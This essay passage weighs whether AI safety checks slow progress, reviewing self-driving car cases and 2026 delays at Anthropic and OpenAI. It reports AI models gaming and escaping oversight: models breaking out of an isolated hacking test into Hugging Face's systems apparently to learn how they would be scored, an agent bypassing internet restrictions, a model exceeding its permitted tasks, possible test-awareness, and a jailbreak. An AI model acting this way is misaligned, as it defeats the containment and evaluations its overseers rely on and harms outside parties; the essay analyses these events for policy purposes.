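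Waymo kept growing: it reported more than 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 and more than 250,000 in April 2025. In 2025, its researchers Kusano and colleagues published a comparison with human drivers that covered 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January of that year. They found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than people would have had on comparable roads.

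The study comes from the company, and the result depends on how well the researchers matched the roads and estimated how many human crashes go unreported. Even so, a modest error in the comparison would not easily explain an 85% difference. Average drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so the study would show little about deaths even if the cars had caused none.

The Cruise case shows that a serious failure can halt a whole service within weeks, and that a company loses more when the regulator no longer trusts its reports. The case doesn't establish that Cruise failed because it rushed, or that Waymo grew because it checked its cars more carefully. It also doesn't show that the safety gate separates good systems from bad ones, since both companies had the same permits. A permit also couldn't enable the Cruise car to recognise that someone was underneath it.

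Waymo uses detailed maps, lasers and radar as well as cameras, and tests extensively in each area before it carries passengers there without a driver. Tesla relies mainly on cameras and learns from millions of customers' cars, whose owners must supervise the driving software. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat of each car to intervene if necessary. In January 2026 Tesla said that it had begun to offer some rides there without an employee in the car. Waymo's slower method will look less necessary if Tesla's service grows quickly and safely, but wise if Tesla has a crash like Cruise's.

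Neither outcome would prove much, because the three companies differ in far more than how they test. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and had a rich parent company that could wait years for revenue, so its money may explain both its patience and its growth. Cruise had weaker software in at least one respect and managers who handled a crisis badly. Tesla already had a car factory and a large fleet. With only three companies and at least five plausible explanations, the evidence would fit almost any of them.

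When serious crashes are rare, chance also plays a large part in which companies survive. Suppose two companies' cars are equally safe, and each company has a 30% chance of closing because of a crash in its first two years. The chance that exactly one of them closes is then 42%. If the survivor had tested for longer, observers would probably credit the testing.

Comparing cities would be more informative than comparing companies. Arizona and Texas have required less of driverless cars than California has, and Waymo runs services in all three states. If Waymo expanded sooner with the same cars where the rules were lighter, its money and engineers would not explain the difference, but the weather, the width of the streets or the demand for taxis still might.

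## Case reports from AI laboratories, 2025 to 2026

AI developers have mostly set their own safety requirements. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Other leading companies followed with similar policies. Because these policies are all voluntary, a company can change its own requirements, which makes a delay at an AI laboratory harder to interpret than a wait for FDA approval.

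Anthropic changed one of its safety commitments before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its tests suggested that the model might help a novice build a biological weapon, so it released Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Its 2023 policy had promised that it would define level 4, including tests for early warning signs, by the time it reached level 3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy in force in May 2025 gave general thresholds for level 4 but no detailed warning-sign tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The one promise that might have delayed the release had lapsed by the time the model was ready.

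### Ten delays

In 2026 the delays became longer and more public. The table lists the main ones at Anthropic and OpenAI. "Planned check" means the company held something back because of a model's capabilities or unfinished safety work. "Failed check" means a model or its safeguards fell short of a standard. "Incident" means a model had already done something it should not have.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | Known cost | Cause |
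|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos | About four months | Part of a lead of several months | Planned check |
| June | Anthropic: all use of Claude Fable, on government orders | At least a week | Not stated | Failed check |
| August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Not stated | Incident |
| August | Anthropic: some security tests and riskier training | Several weeks | Not stated | Incident |
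| September | OpenAI: public access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities | No end date | Not stated | Planned check |
| September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | No end date | Not stated | Incident |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The October launch | Failed check |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Part of its lead | Planned check |
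| By November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until misuse filters improve | Some launches postponed | Failed check |
| By November | Anthropic: full internal use of one model | Not stated | Not stated | Planned check |

Three of the ten delays were pauses that followed incidents, and these should not be blamed on checking. In the break-even condition, a pause after an incident is a late repair, so it counts as time lost to checking too little. The other seven delays are better evidence for the speed objection.

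The longest of these is the hold on Mythos. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei saying in October that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back from February to June. The hold gave less protection than its length suggests, because an unauthorised group got access to the model in April, on the same day Anthropic announced that it was too dangerous for the public.

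The US government made Anthropic take Fable offline because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and said the model could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. On the seventh day of the ban, the blogger thezvi argued in *AI #173* that no fix was possible, because a model good at writing secure code is also good at finding weaknesses in code. If he was right, Anthropic could meet the government's condition only by making Fable worse at programming or by letting it answer the requests that the safeguards were meant to block. Fable later returned, and Anthropic released version 5.2 in November.

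OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, but the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. Most customers faced almost no delay. Counting release dates would miss the delay for a security engineer who has a legitimate use for the restricted abilities and is still waiting for them.

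GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a check that stopped a product. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. By late October commentators were looking ahead to version 6.2, so 6.1 may never reach the public. Customers would have given the model access to their files and accounts, and a model that exceeds its permissions is poorly suited to that use, though a supporter of the speed objection can count 6.1 as a lost product.

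### What Anthropic delayed in November

Many news reports conflated two measures that Anthropic disclosed on 30 November. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. The six-week figure does not appear in the passage Johnson quotes from Amodei's essay. Amodei writes there that Anthropic accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment", and he gives an example of each. The company held back the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

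The six-week delay applies to pretraining the next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes this delay from the hold on releases. The difference matters for the speed objection because the hold keeps finished models from customers now, whereas the delay affects a model that does not exist yet and that nobody outside the company could have used for months.

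Amodei said that no particular incident had led to the training delay. Anthropic is using part of the time to set up computing systems that make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* (2026). Protecting weights doesn't test whether the model works, so it isn't validation in the sense used here, and it could delay training however thoroughly a company tested its models. Only the part of the six weeks spent on alignment bears directly on the objection.

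The delay may also be older than the announcement. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, warned investors about a training delay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic had put off pretraining a new base model for over a month to guard against theft of its weights. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay. That is an inference, but the descriptions match closely, so I have counted the delay once.

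### What the delays cost

Anthropic's IPO prospectus contains the most useful admission for the speed objection, because a company that misleads investors can be sued. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company warned investors its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" without similar constraints. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that it also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals. But lawyers write risk factors to cover whatever might go wrong, so these warnings show that a loss is possible, not how large it would be.

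More than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so a late model matters a great deal. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, launching it six weeks late would cost nearly $800 million in sales. The loss would be larger if customers left for a competitor in those weeks and did not come back.

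A delay also puts a company's lead over its competitors at risk. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that the American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but only 12% to 23% of the lead over China. A company that delays alone therefore loses much more of its lead over American competitors than the country loses of the national lead that worries the White House. The actual loss is somewhat less than six weeks because, as Amodei says in a footnote, smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it.

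Two other figures are weak evidence about cost. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when it had stopped some of its tests and training, but thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to strong competition from Astra. The share price rose by 15.9% on the day that Amodei announced the delay, which might suggest that investors saw no cost in it. But Tech Trenches, which is unsympathetic to the company, points out that an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that same day, so many funds had to buy them whatever they thought of the essay.

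### Did progress slow down?

While some models were delayed, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company told investors a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was part of staying at the frontier. Critics cite these launches as evidence that the slowdown is mostly talk.

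The launches show that Anthropic could check its models and still release them often. They are weak evidence about the effect of the training delay, because a model released in September has usually finished pretraining well before then. Any slowdown from moving the next run to January would appear some time in 2027.

METR, which ran the trials of AI coding tools, has produced better evidence about the pace of research. It reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. So research at Anthropic, one of the companies that talk most about safety, sped up in a year when the company held back Mythos for four months and paused some of its training.

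That counts against the claim that checking stops progress. It is much weaker evidence that checking doesn't slow progress at all, because Anthropic's use of its own AI probably accounts for around 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled and AI supplied four fifths of the increase, everything else together raised it by about 20%. METR had no version of Anthropic without the checks for comparison, so the company might have gained 30% or 40% from those other sources without them, or it might have lost time to accidents.

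The measure is also narrow because it covers well-specified tasks. Success on these tasks is fairly clear, so it is easier to train a model on them with an automatic checker. Progress on vaguer work may have been slower. A programmer who uses Claude writes in Tech Trenches that he avoided the newest model for most of the year. He cites about five weeks when Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding tool. One customer's complaint can't refute METR's estimate, and it concerns adoption, while METR's figure concerns research. Adoption and research may well have moved at different speeds in 2026.

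Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind the METR review's published conclusion. METR also called the evidence from staff very hard to interpret.

### Would better containment have saved time?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills in which they were supposed to be isolated. METR's investigators later concluded that the models seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test would be scored. The target was therefore the check itself, a danger that does not arise with stents.

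OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Could containing the models properly from the start have taken less time?

Suppose a laboratory runs ten large security tests a year, and its engineers spend a day before each one trying to break out of the test environment. If everyone else had to wait for them, the laboratory would lose ten days a year, and the precaution would save time only if it prevented a two-week pause in at least seven years out of ten. But engineers can normally do this work while training continues. If only one of the ten days delays other work, the precaution makes up for the delay by preventing one such pause every 14 years.

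Such failures were far more common in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Some of the causes were simple. Anthropic said that an error had left a test environment connected to the internet despite instructions to disable access, and Meta also blamed a misconfiguration. An engineer can check in minutes whether a test machine has an internet connection, whereas Anthropic had to review 141,000 test runs after the event. The fault also led Anthropic to suspend some of its security tests.

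OpenAI's experience is a reason not to assume that containment always causes so little delay. On 20 September, less than a month after its largest run restarted, an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI announced a second, much broader pause and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It gave no date for resuming, so the length of this pause can't be included in a calculation of the total delay.

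The length of the pauses also overstates the delay caused by poor containment, because OpenAI spent some of that time on better controls that it would eventually have needed for more capable models. Even so, the July break-in is a good example of a fault that was repaired late and took weeks to repair. The delay doesn't include the harm to Hugging Face, which had no say in how carefully OpenAI ran its tests.

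### How long do testers get?

A check can be quick because it is efficient or because someone has cut it short. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside testers had only days to examine OpenAI's latest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process faster.

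Both sides may be right, since automated tests are quick at finding what their designers already thought of. For surprises, time matters more. Suppose testers find a certain hidden fault after 60 days on average, and are equally likely to find it on any day that they are still looking. The chance that they find it within t days is

1 − e^(−t/60)

| Length of the testing window | Chance of finding the fault |
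|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% |
| 14 days | 21% |
| 30 days | 39% |
| 90 days | 78% |
| 180 days | 95% |

On these invented figures, discovery is nearly certain in a six-month window but unlikely in a week. A second independent team of the same size would raise the chance of discovery within 30 days from 39% to 63%. A company in a hurry can therefore make up for some of the lost time by hiring more testers, as long as they don't all try the same things.

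More testing time helps less if the model behaves differently during tests. Anthropic told investors that its models' possible awareness of being tested puts a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety, and that some capabilities may be discovered only after release. If a fault doesn't appear in any test the model recognises, finding it could take years on average, so testing for a month instead of a week would hardly help. Testers would do better to spend the time making their tests look like ordinary use.

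Testing windows may shrink further even if nobody decides to shorten them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company admits new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. This applies Amodei's forecast about drug candidates to his own company's models. A company that keeps producing better models either needs more testers or must let models wait longer for testing, and it has little room to wait if it has already promised customers a launch date.

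### What testing costs

A 2024 estimate put the cost of evaluating a frontier model at $235,000, or 0.12% of the $191 million cost of training it. Supporters of compulsory testing can fairly cite this against the claim that companies can't afford the tests.

The low price of an evaluation doesn't answer the speed objection, because the price doesn't show how long the evaluation will delay a release. Suppose the $235,000 evaluation takes four weeks, nobody may use the model until it ends, and the model would earn an extra $100 million a week. The company then loses $400 million in sales, about 1,700 times what the tests cost. If it runs the same tests while it is still preparing the launch, it loses no sales.

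The estimate is also out of date. In 2024 testers typically asked a model questions and scored its answers. By 2026 they were also watching agents work alone for long periods, and the Anthropic sessions that ended in real break-ins lasted 10 to 34 hours each. METR's review took eleven weeks. If five researchers worked on it full time at $6,000 a week each, their time alone cost $330,000, more than the whole 2024 estimate. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now also work inside Anthropic.

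In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to company figures reported by Wang and Soni. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.12% figure, because it covers safety research as well as testing and is a share of research computing rather than of the cost of one training run. Filters that check a model's output during use account for close to another 5% of running costs for some models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026). These expenses are noticeable for a company that competes on price, but small compared with the cost of launching a successful model a month late.

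### Can anyone outside check a delay?

Almost everything known about these delays comes from the companies themselves. On the six-week delay, Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see the day training begins. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to go ahead. Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but doubts that the delay was as long or as painful as Amodei suggests.

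If the original date was never realistic, Anthropic lost less than six weeks, and the case is weaker evidence that safety work slows research. But a company might also have reasons to play down a delay, for instance when it is about to sell shares. An outside observer can't be certain of either the benefit or the length of the delay.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is even harder to verify, because it allows safety research but forbids capability research, and the same experiment can often serve both. Amodei accepts that an evaluator could judge where the line between them falls, but according to Tech Trenches he doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of who used the model. The shop's finance director would not accept a refund agent if the only check on it were its own word that it had followed the rules.

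Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes them among five proposed principles for legislation, and Anthropic has already let some in. thezvi welcomes the commitment but says that the laboratories have not given evaluators all the access they promised, because full access would expose trade secrets. He also has doubts about written risk assessments, which a company could game, and about compulsory tests with no consequences for failing. He points out that the big laboratories already test their models before release, so a law that only required testing would change little.

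This last point complicates the speed objection. A test without consequences delays a company and makes nobody safer. A check is worth the delay only if legislators let a failed result stop the company from going ahead.

### Thirty days or ninety?

Two heads of AI companies have proposed waiting periods for frontier models. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a review of up to 30 days before a frontier model is released. Amodei wants a law that would keep each new frontier model out of research on its successor for 60 to 90 days. The lengths aren't directly comparable, because Hassabis's review would delay only release, while Amodei's waiting period would slow research and need not delay release at all.

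Under Hassabis's proposal, a company that finishes a model every three months would release each one up to a month later. It would still release four a year, because its researchers could work on the next model during the review. The delay would grow only if reviewers could not keep up and a backlog formed, as happens when a code reviewer is overworked.

The effect of Amodei's proposal depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop a successor with the new model's help, but has to wait 75 days before using it. If its researchers work 90% as fast with the previous model in the meantime, the wait adds only 7.5 days. If they work half as fast, it adds 37.5 days. The rule would therefore have little effect in ordinary times and slow development most when each model greatly speeds up the making of the next. This is sensible,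 because that is the situation Amodei is worried about. Anthropic's own 14-day trial would add less than two days in the first case and 7 in the second.

According to the table of chances above, testers would find the hidden fault in about 40% of cases during a 30-day review, before the public had the model. With 60 to 90 days, they would find it in 63% to 78% of cases, but possibly after millions of people had started using the model. That may still be early enough if the danger is that a flawed model will help to build a flawed successor, but it is too late if the danger is that a criminal will misuse the model next week.

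Amodei distinguishes two ways of slowing AI beyond these waits. A law could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training or release of models above certain capability levels until safeguards catch up. Johnson reports that he prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A company can shorten such a block by doing better safety work, but it can do nothing about a cap on computing power. The second method resembles the FDA's published guidelines for new devices, which shortened approval times because companies knew what they had to show.

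Judging by Tech Trenches' summary, the bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October was much weaker on this point. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Such a check would almost never delay a model. Amodei's November essay goes further but comes without bill text, so it is hard to say how often the check he proposes would block one.

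Tech Trenches also objects that waiting periods and evaluators favour companies that are already rich. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares and has the money to cover a 90-day wait, while a smaller laboratory would face the same wait with far less. Any fixed cost has this effect, which is the best reason to apply these rules only at the frontier, as Amodei proposes. A firm that reaches the frontier has usually spent so much on computing that the evaluators' fees are minor by comparison, though the months of delay may still matter.

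A longer wait before release is not always safer. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* considers a policy in which companies withhold their best models from the public long enough for defenders to always use them first. The post grants that this might be the best protection against catastrophic misuse, but it would be expensive and take great discipline. If a company held back several generations of models and then released the latest, the public would face a sudden jump in what AI can do, without having experienced the steps in between. The hold on Mythos lasted four months and ended in a single release. Whether people were better prepared in June than they would have been in February depends on what defenders did with the model during those months.
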